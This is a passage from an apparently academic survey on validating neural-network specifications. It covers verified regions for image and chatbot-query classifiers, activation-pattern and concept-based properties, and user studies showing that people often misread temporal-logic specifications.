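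A proof for a small ε covers very little, because it excludes all changes like moving a digit two pixels to the left. People still read the shifted digit as the same, but many pixels change from black to white, which is a distance of 1.

One could instead replace ℓ∞ with a distance closer to human perception. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is, in general, as hard as building a perfect classifier. Suppose that under some distance every picture of a 3 were closer to all other 3s than to any picture of another digit, and likewise for the other digits. One could then keep a single example of each digit and label any new picture correctly by its nearest example.

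The proof doesn't rule out a distance that is better but still imperfect. When the team trained networks to ignore small rotations and shifts as well as changes in brightness, they agreed with people more often, though still less often than a network with no robustness training. A distance that ignores small shifts would probably improve certificates similarly, but people would have to look at the pictures near its limit too.

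These percentages describe only MNIST, a simple data set, and classifiers from 2020 or earlier. The team chose MNIST because it was then the only image task on which anyone had achieved robustness to large changes. For photographs, they could only illustrate the problem. In one example, the alteration replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same total size is invisible. Anyone using a newer certified classifier would need to repeat the comparison with human judgement at that classifier's ε.

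### From sentences to boxes

Text adds a difficulty because people can't read a point that lies between two sentences in a classifier's input space. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied classifiers meant to screen questions sent to a chatbot and recognise those that need a controlled answer. One data set has 6,800 sentences, half of which are ways of asking "Are you a robot?", a question that proposed laws would require chatbots to answer truthfully. The other data set has 2,917 queries, about half of them medical.

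A language model called an encoder first turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers. It is trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. A small network with 30 inputs then assigns the vector to a class. The verifier examines only this small network, so the embedding gap here is the mismatch between a sentence's meaning and the position the encoder gives it.

The simplest region to verify is a cube that extends ε from a sentence's vector along every dimension. Casadio and colleagues also built regions from rewrites of each sentence. They introduced typing errors, removed, repeated or reordered words, and had language models rephrase whole sentences. They then took the smallest box containing the vectors of the sentence and its rewrites.

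Suppose, in two dimensions, that a sentence is at (0.2, 0.5) and two rewrites are at (0.1, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.4). The smallest box that contains all three and has sides parallel to the axes runs from 0.1 to 0.3 horizontally and from 0.4 to 0.6 vertically. It includes the corner (0.3, 0.6), although no sentence lies there. Casadio and colleagues therefore rotate the axes to follow the data. The three points lie on a line, so a rotated box can contain them without including the corner.

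They measure verifiability, the share of regions for which the verifier proves that the network always gives the intended class. They also measure generalisability by generating more rewrites and counting how many fall inside a region, to check whether the regions contain anything useful. The table gives both measures for a network without robustness training, with ERAN as the incomplete verifier.

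| Regions | Robot questions: proven | Robot questions: rewrites inside | Medical: proven | Medical: rewrites inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around rewrites | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

A report that gave only the share of successful proofs would make the smallest cubes look excellent, but for the medical queries they contain only 10 of 11,209 rewrites. Someone told that the classifier is "97.86% verified" would expect it to cope with typing errors, but the proofs cover almost none of them.

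The boxes do better, and training the network on them helps further. With the complete verifier Marabou, the share proven rose to 45.12% for robot questions and 82.24% for medical ones. The table includes rewrites that fall into unverified regions, so the 47.67% figure overstates what the proofs cover.

A later experiment uses rewrites by the chatbot Vicuna and counts only those inside verified regions. The best network was verified on 73.47% of the medical regions, and those regions contained 70.6% of the rewrites. For robot questions, the figures were 21.89% and 21.65%. The figures in each pair may be close because, as the paper describes it, the regions and the test use rewrites generated in the same way from the same sentences. If they are the same rewrites, every region contains its own by construction, and the test reveals little about questions that real users would type.

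More than three quarters of the rewritten robot questions lie outside every verified region. The network may still recognise them, but the proofs don't guarantee it. An operator who needs the chatbot to disclose its identity every time could not rely on these proofs alone.

### Do the sentences inside a box still mean the same?

A box can also contain sentences that belong to another class. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they like to chat to a human and asks "are you one?" Vicuna rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about being a robot. If a box includes the rephrased sentence, the verifier proves that the classifier will treat it as a question about being a robot.

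To see how common such rewrites are, two annotators each judged 290 pairs of original and rewritten sentences. They rated how similar the meanings were from 1 to 4 and decided whether the original label was still correct. Their answers on the label are below, with a slash between the two annotators' figures.

| Rewrites | Label still correct | Label now wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot data, by rule | 88% / 85% | 1% / 5% | 11% / 10% |
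| Robot data, by Vicuna | 78% / 70% | 20% / 24% | 2% / 6% |
| Medical data, by rule | 90% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 3% |
| Medical data, by Vicuna | 88% / 74% | 4% / 0% | 8% / 26% |

The two annotators often disagreed about which sentences had changed class. Their agreement on labels was 0.29, where 1 is perfect, which Casadio and colleagues rate as below satisfactory. They disagreed partly because the class itself is unclear. The researchers ask, for instance, whether a chatbot should have to disclose what it is when someone asks about its favourite food. A verifier can't settle this, and two annotators are too few to settle it. More annotators might reveal which questions people generally consider to be about identity and which the law or the operator has to decide.

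The team also tried to remove bad rewrites automatically by discarding any pair in which the vectors of the original and the rewrite had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The filter raised the share of proven regions for robot questions from 15.92% to 21.89%, but it relies on the same encoder whose placement of sentences is in doubt. The filter kept 92% of Vicuna's rewrites of medical queries, while the annotators gave the top score for sameness of meaning to only about half of the medical rewrites they saw.

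Casadio and colleagues measured embedding error, the share of regions that contain at least one known sentence from the other class. The highest value was 0.09%, or 3 of 3,400 regions, and the medical data had no cases. One of the misplaced sentences was "You a chump", a rewrite of "Are you a chump?", which fell in a region for questions about robots. Casadio and colleagues conclude that the problem is real but doesn't seem severe.

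That may be too optimistic. The denominator includes all 3,400 regions, but the count differs between networks tested on the same regions, so it appears to cover only verified ones. If so, the rate is 3 of about 744, or 0.4%, which is still low.

The measure also counts only sentences that began in the other class. It omits robot questions that were no longer robot questions after Vicuna rephrased them, although the annotators found this change in a fifth or more of Vicuna's rewrites in the robot data. If each of five rephrasings had an independent 20% chance of changing class, about two thirds of the boxes would contain at least one such sentence before filtering. A test closer to the one with digits would take sentences from inside the verified boxes, whatever their origin, and ask people what the sentences mean.

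How much these errors matter depends on what the classifier is for. A chatbot does little harm if it discloses its identity to someone who called it a chump, but Casadio and colleagues point out that the same error would be dangerous in a filter verified to pass only safe sentences.

### Activation patterns as specifications

Small regions around known examples can also fail to cover new ones, as *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) showed on MNIST. The largest ε in the 2021 verifier competition was 0.05, but even the two most similar pictures of the same digit are much further apart than that. Certifying a region of that size around every training picture could therefore leave every test picture uncovered.

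They propose to define regions by which of the network's ReLU units are on and which are off. A unit is on for a given input if its output is positive. An activation pattern lists some units that must be on and some that must be off, and leaves the rest free. In one of their small examples, ten points of the same class pass through a network with six units. For eight of the points, only units 1, 4 and 6 are on. For the other two, unit 2 is also on. The pattern for this class therefore leaves unit 2 free and fixes the other five.

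For larger networks, a threshold δ determines which units are in the pattern for a digit. A unit is included as "on" if it is on for at least a share δ of that digit's training pictures, and as "off" if it is on for at most a share 1 − δ. Lowering δ adds units to the pattern, so fewer pictures match it. The table shows this for the digit 1, which has 1,135 test pictures.

| δ | Pictures of 1 that follow the pattern | Pictures of other digits that follow it |
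|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

With δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every input that follows the pattern as 1, however far the input is from any known picture. This pattern covers 84% of the test pictures of 1. The version with δ = 1 covers 99%, but Marabou found inputs that follow it and get another label. As with the text regions, the proof becomes easier as the region shrinks.

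Geng and colleagues call the verified pattern a candidate for a "machine-checkable definition of digit 1". Because they took the pattern from the network, it defines what this network classifies as a 1. If the network had learned to classify some 7s as 1s, the pattern could include those 7s and the proof would still succeed. They show a test picture labelled 7 that the verified pattern assigns to 1. In their count, no picture of another digit follows the 0.99 pattern, so this one may come from a different setting. They consider the picture ambiguous to people too, which is plausible, but only people other than the researchers could confirm it.

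They also proved that with δ = 0.99 no input can follow the patterns of two different digits. This rules out contradictions between the patterns, but wrong patterns would also pass if they didn't contradict each other.

Validating the pattern for 1 means checking whether people see a 1 in the inputs that follow it. The 959 test pictures are weak evidence that they do, because they resemble the training pictures from which the pattern came. The region can extend beyond the surroundings of known pictures, so it may include pictures that look like nothing at all. An engineer could use the verifier to find inputs that follow the pattern but differ greatly from every training picture, then show them to people, as Tramèr and colleagues did with their altered digits. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) continues this line of work and examines whether the correlation between patterns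 and predictions can be trusted or verified. A verifier can check whether the network's predictions match the pattern, but not whether people's labels do.

Patterns can also make an ordinary robustness result look better than it is. Geng and colleagues took seven pictures for which attackers had found a harmful change within the competition's limits. When they considered only changed pictures that still follow the pattern, they could prove robustness for six of the seven at ε = 0.3. But the network is the same, and an attacker has no reason to stay within the pattern. The result is useful if the system checks at run time whether each input follows the pattern and treats the network's answer as guaranteed only when it does.

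### Properties written in human concepts

A list of units that must be on or off is unreadable to anyone who might object to it. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, let people write properties in words. Their language can express, for example, that if a classifier predicts "truck", then wheels must be more strongly present in the picture than ears:

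predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears.

Mangal and colleagues use CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, to give "wheels" a numerical meaning. CLIP turns pictures and text into vectors in the same space and places a picture near the captions that fit it. They average the vectors of several captions that mention wheels, then measure the strength of "wheels" in a picture as the cosine similarity between that average and the picture's vector.

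The researchers fit a linear formula (a matrix and a constant) that converts the tested classifier's internal vectors into CLIP's. A verifier can then work with the classifier's last layers and the formula, without processing pixels or CLIP's large image encoder. They tried this on a classifier for RIVAL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, annotated with attributes such as wheels.

An engineer can read "wheels > ears" and disagree with it, which is an advantage over pixel distances and activation patterns. But the engineer will read it as a statement about wheels, while the verifier checks a statement about directions in a vector space. If a direction had the wrong label, the explanation would be false even though the numbers were unchanged, as with the concepts in Agua. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that a concept's strength should ideally match human understanding, and they check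 this statistically. The match has to hold for comparisons between concepts, because the properties consist of such comparisons. If CLIP scored "ears" slightly higher than "wheels" on all photographs, including those of trucks, both scores could still rise and fall correctly, but the property would fail for no good reason. Researchers could test the comparisons by showing people photographs, asking which of two concepts is more evident, and checking their answers against the computed order.

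The conversion formula needs its own check. Mangal and colleagues choose it to minimise the average error over a set of training pictures, so it can still be inaccurate for a picture of an unusual truck. A proof would then apply to a concept strength that neither CLIP nor a person would assign to that picture.

The meaning of a proof also depends on the inputs it covers, which the user chooses. They can be a region of the input space or just a collection of test pictures. If the proof covers only test pictures, a classifier that recognises trucks by the road beneath them could satisfy "wheels > ears", because the trucks in the pictures have wheels. The property would then not ensure that the model predicts "truck" for the right reasons, which is the purpose Mangal and colleagues give for such properties.

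The paper's approach relies on experts in the application to supply the properties. Stating the properties in words makes this easier, but the expert still has to check each sentence against its formula. One of the paper's examples requires a picture with "metallic" and "wheels" but without "ears" to be a truck or a car. The explanation instead describes a picture that contains "metallic" and "ears" but not "ears". This is an obvious slip, but a property with that condition would be vacuous, because no picture could meet it.

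## Whether people can tell what a formal specification allows

To review a property, a person has to work out everything it permits and compare that with what they want. In most of the cases so far, the researchers who wrote the properties did this themselves. Several experiments since 2020 have measured how well other people do it, using specifications in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how a system behaves over time. Researchers often claim that people can easily interpret such specifications. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 making this claim. Three cited research on human understanding, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

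### A small formula and an unwelcome trace

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes measurements that change over time, mostly with two operators. G[a,b] φ ("globally") means that φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds from now. F[a,b] φ ("finally") means that φ holds at one or more moments in that window. Someone who wants the toy video player to protect its buffer b might write

G[0,600](b < 5 → F[0,10](quality = low)).

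In words, whenever the buffer is below 5 seconds during the first ten minutes, the player is on low quality at some point in the next 10 seconds.

A trace is a record of one run of the system. Suppose that in one trace the buffer stays at 1 second while the player alternates between 4 seconds of low quality and 8 seconds of high quality. Low quality is never more than 8 seconds away, so the trace satisfies the formula, although the player keeps returning to high quality with almost nothing buffered. The engineer probably wanted the player to switch to low quality and stay there for a while. Replacing the last part with F[0,10] G[0,20](quality = low) would require at least 20 seconds of low quality.

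Each operator in the original formula is easy to explain, but it is hard to think of the unwanted run that satisfies the formula.

### Capture the flag with 62 people

Siu and colleagues tested this skill with a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches a flag and brings it home while avoiding the red agents, which never move. Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. A case consisted of a starting position and an STL specification of the plans that blue may follow, and there were three possible answers:

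- valid, because every plan that meets the specification wins;
- invalid, because no plan can meet it;
- invalid, because some plan meets it and blue still loses.

The second answer covers the equivalent of a vacuous property.

The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and from formal methods research groups. The team counted 13 as familiar with formal methods, after lowering the self-ratings of people who had misunderstood the term. All participants received an introduction to the notation and did practice questions with feedback. They earned more money for more correct answers.

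On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Many participants leaned towards calling specifications valid. They were right more than half the time about valid specifications, but less than half the time about specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. In a real review, mistaking a bad specification for a valid one is the more dangerous kind of error, because the bad specification gets through.

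The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The text version put every symbol into words, so unfamiliar notation can't explain all the errors. Accuracy also did not depend significantly on the length of the specification (17 to 49 symbols) or on how deeply its parts were nested, though participants showed a slight trend towards more errors on more complex specifications.

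People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher, with a correlation of 0.28. However, the 13 who were familiar with the field were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. The group of 13 is small, and Siu and colleagues point out that experts rarely check specifications by hand like this. Still, these results give little support for relying on an expert's confidence when reviewing a specification.

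### What carries over to neural networks

The specifications in this experiment constrained the plans of a game-playing agent. None was an input-output property of a neural network, so applying the results to the networking cases is an inference. Siu and colleagues do not claim that their figures predict performance in real validation work.

A property like "if t is at least 6, pick high" has no time windows, so people may well find it easier to judge. Operators also know their systems much better than the participants knew the game. But the participants had an exact definition of winning, while an operator's idea of good streaming is vaguer. Requirements over sequences, such as those for Aurora, are more like the game. Even one-step properties can mislead, as when a limit on one aircraft advisory's score looked like a guarantee about the advice. An experiment with network engineers and the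 properties of a real controller would show how much of the difficulty remains.

### Asking people to construct examples

If people approve a specification after finding one winning plan, making them look for more plans might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu, tried this with 55 people and a simpler game in a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024). A blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would average 50% correct.

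One group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". The other two also had to support each answer with trajectories that met the specification, either three that won for "valid" or one that lost for "invalid". In one of these two groups, software checked each trajectory and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Group | Mean accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
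| Examples, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, but their accuracy did not differ significantly, even though the exercise roughly doubled the time people spent. The exercise could still have a moderate benefit. Scores varied widely, and each group had 13 to 15 people left after the team excluded eight who had given up, so the experiment would probably have missed an improvement smaller than about 15 percentage points.

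The trajectories suggest why the exercise helped so little. Without feedback, 34% of them did not meet the specification, although the instructions required it. When the specification was invalid, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have supplied trajectories that met it than people who answered correctly. The specification did allow their winning trajectories, but three winning examples can't show that it forbids every losing one. Some people answered "invalid" correctly but for the wrong reason, because they relied on a losing trajectory that the specification forbids.

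The overall accuracy of 65% does not show that people had improved since 2023, because the game, the specifications and the number of possible answers had all changed. The bias towards "valid" did not clearly recur, since a specification's validity did not significantly predict whether people judged it correctly. But people's confidence was again a poor guide to whether they were correct.

One participant described a promising strategy of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it could not get caught, the participant checked whether it could fail to reach the target in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or recruiting people who do so professionally, such as lawyers and forensic accountants, but they have not tested either idea.

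### How people misread temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is an older logic, related to STL, that describes a sequence of states without measuring time in seconds. Its main operators are "always", "eventually", "next" (in the following state) and "until". *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies how people misread LTL. The work began after a robotics talk in which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to LTL.

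First, 90 students wrote questions for each other, which brought out confusions that experts might not have thought of. Another 57 students and 29 researchers then answered the most revealing questions, and 11 more students thought aloud while answering them. The 57 students got 23% of translations from LTL into English wrong and 47% of translations from English into LTL. The researchers got 15% and 28% wrong. The formulas were far shorter than most real specifications and described a panel with three lights.

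A second study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, added more types of error. The table shows some of the errors from both studies.

| Formula | Misreading | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x until y | x stops when y begins | x may continue |
| x until y | y might never happen | y must happen eventually |
| red → next(next(next(red))) | Applies whenever red is on | Applies only to the first state |
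| next(next(red)) | Red is on for several states in a row | Red is on two states from now |
| eventually(red and next(always(not red))) | Red is on exactly once | Red may also be on earlier |

In the 2022 study, half of the 57 students and two of the researchers made the error in the second row when translating LTL into English. The last row shows a frequent error in writing formulas. Fourteen people in the second study made it, including attendees of a research symposium on temporal logic. The formula describes the end of the trace correctly but does not restrict its beginning.

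Another question in the 2022 study asked about a formula that requires a red light to go off in the state after any state where it is on, and to come on again in the one after that. Eight people wrote that the light blinks forever, but the formula holds vacuously if the light never comes on. Greenman and colleagues think asking for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it might have prevented this error. Hurley and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt this, although their participants had a harder task.

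The second study also measured how often people misjudged whether a single trace satisfies a formula. The table gives the share of wrong answers for four of its groups.

| Group | Judging one trace | LTL into English | English into LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Beginners, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |
| Students on a temporal-logic course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
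| Symposium attendees and colleagues | 8% | 20% | 34% |

The groups answered partly different questions, and many of the symposium attendees had only 15 minutes, so the table can't be used to rank the groups. In every group, though, judging a single trace was the easiest task. The trained students rarely misjudged a trace, but a quarter of the formulas they wrote were wrong.

This suggests that reviewers should judge examples wherever possible. However, the capture-the-flag task requires judging every plan the specification permits, and someone who judges each example correctly can still miss the plan that matters. People may also be less reliable when a trace violates a formula. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 answers, they found that correct answers about such traces did not significantly outnumber wrong ones in one of the three rounds.

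### When a language model writes the formula

A language model can translate an English requirement into LTL, but someone still has to check the formula, and the people who most need the help usually cannot read it. Translating the formula back into English is a weak check because the 2023 participants were no more accurate with English text than with symbols, and the English may hide the error. For example, most people would take "the motor stays on until the robot arrives" to mean that the motor then stops. A model might write "on until arrived" and translate it back into nearly the same sentence, but the formula allows the motor to keep running after the robot arrives.

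*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a method that uses examples to choose a formula. A language model proposes several formulas, and the software looks for traces that one formula accepts and another rejects. The user decides whether each trace fits the requirement, and these decisions eliminate formulas until one remains. If none remains, the software reports a problem.

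For the requirement that a red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first, two of the candidates are

- red and eventually(always(not red));
- (not red) until (red and next(always(not red))).

The trace "off, on, then off forever" satisfies only the second formula, and "on, on, then off forever" satisfies only the first. Anyone who understands the requirement can tell that only the first trace is acceptable, which rules out the first formula.

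Prasad and colleagues tested the method on people with essentially no knowledge of LTL. Participants chose a formula without reading any, by classifying a median of only 13 traces when there were nine candidates, 10 when there were seven and 8 when there were three.

The candidates in this test were answers people had given in the earlier surveys, so the test does not show how often a language model's proposals include a correct formula. If every candidate has the same mistake, no trace can reveal it by separating them. PICK can also generate variants with known misreadings, such as a missing "always", so the candidates are more likely to differ where people commonly go wrong. A misunderstanding not in the catalogue of known misreadings could still go undetected.

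*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a similar method for people who know what behaviour they want but cannot write it in temporal logic. The user labels traces as acceptable or not and answers questions in plain language where possible. Each label eliminates every formula that disagrees with it, so the search can begin with millions of candidates. But one wrong label can eliminate the correct formula. If a person mislabels one trace in 20 and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in ten traces is about 40%. Repeating a few traces in a different order would catch some careless errors, but not a consistent misunderstanding.

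Examples can also help people who write formulas themselves. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) presents STL Debugger, which plots example signals for a formula so that its author can compare them with what they meant and revise the formula. The researchers used it to formalize critical driving scenarios and found it useful even with their background in logic, but they reported only their own experience, without a comparison group.

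Training is another option. Prasad and colleagues also built the LTL Tutor, an online program that infers a learner's misconceptions from wrong answers and chooses further questions to target them. They measure progress within the tutor by relating the chance of a correct answer to the number of questions a learner has completed, allowing for the difficulty of each formula. This does not show whether users become better at reviewing a specification, which a test like capture the flag could measure.

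### Designing a review

None of the aids tested on capture-the-flag tasks significantly raised accuracy. The experiments still suggest how to organise a review of a neural network's properties, though some steps have more evidence than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Put the formula into English or a decision tree | Tested in 2023, with no significant gain |
| Have reviewers construct examples | Tested in 2024, with no significant gain |
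| Show reviewers accepted and rejected examples | Tested for choosing between formulas, but not for approving a finished specification |
| Mix in deliberately wrong specifications | Used to measure accuracy, but not tested as an aid |
| Record answers before showing the proof result | Untested in these experiments |

Software should generate the examples, because reviewers who construct their own often choose easy cases or violate the specification. The examples should also lie close to the boundary of what the property allows. For the requirement that Pensieve should not lower the bitrate when throughput rises, a solver could produce one case where the bitrate drops from 4300 to 1850 kbit/s and another where it drops from 4300 to 1200. The property as checked allows the first drop but not the second, and an operator could object to the first without knowing formal logic. These examples show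 what the property would permit in any network, whereas a decision map shows what one network does. In STL, software can also calculate how close a trace comes to violating a formula, and Hurley and colleagues propose showing reviewers varied traces that only just satisfy it.

Planting deliberate errors in specifications helps estimate how often an approved specification is wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 specifications are wrong, and a reviewer approves 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The reviewer then approves 72 correct specifications and 12 wrong ones, so 14% of the approved specifications are wrong, compared with 20% before the review. This calculation requires the rate at which the reviewer approves wrong specifications, which planted errors can estimate. The planted errors should resemble real mistakes, such as a reversed inequality, a threshold in the wrong units, a missing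 "always", or the omission of a second requirement that would rule out a network with constant output. The organiser has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before anyone uses the specifications.

Reviewers should give their answers before they learn whether the network satisfies the property. Knowing that it does may make them more inclined to approve the property, particularly if people tend to approve specifications anyway. This is plausible but needs a test. One could give two groups of reviewers the same properties, some of them wrong, and show only one group the proof results before they answer. *Empirical Formal Methods* (ter Beek and Ferrari, 2022) recommends separate groups because people who do the same task twice may do better the second time from practice, or worse from fatigue.
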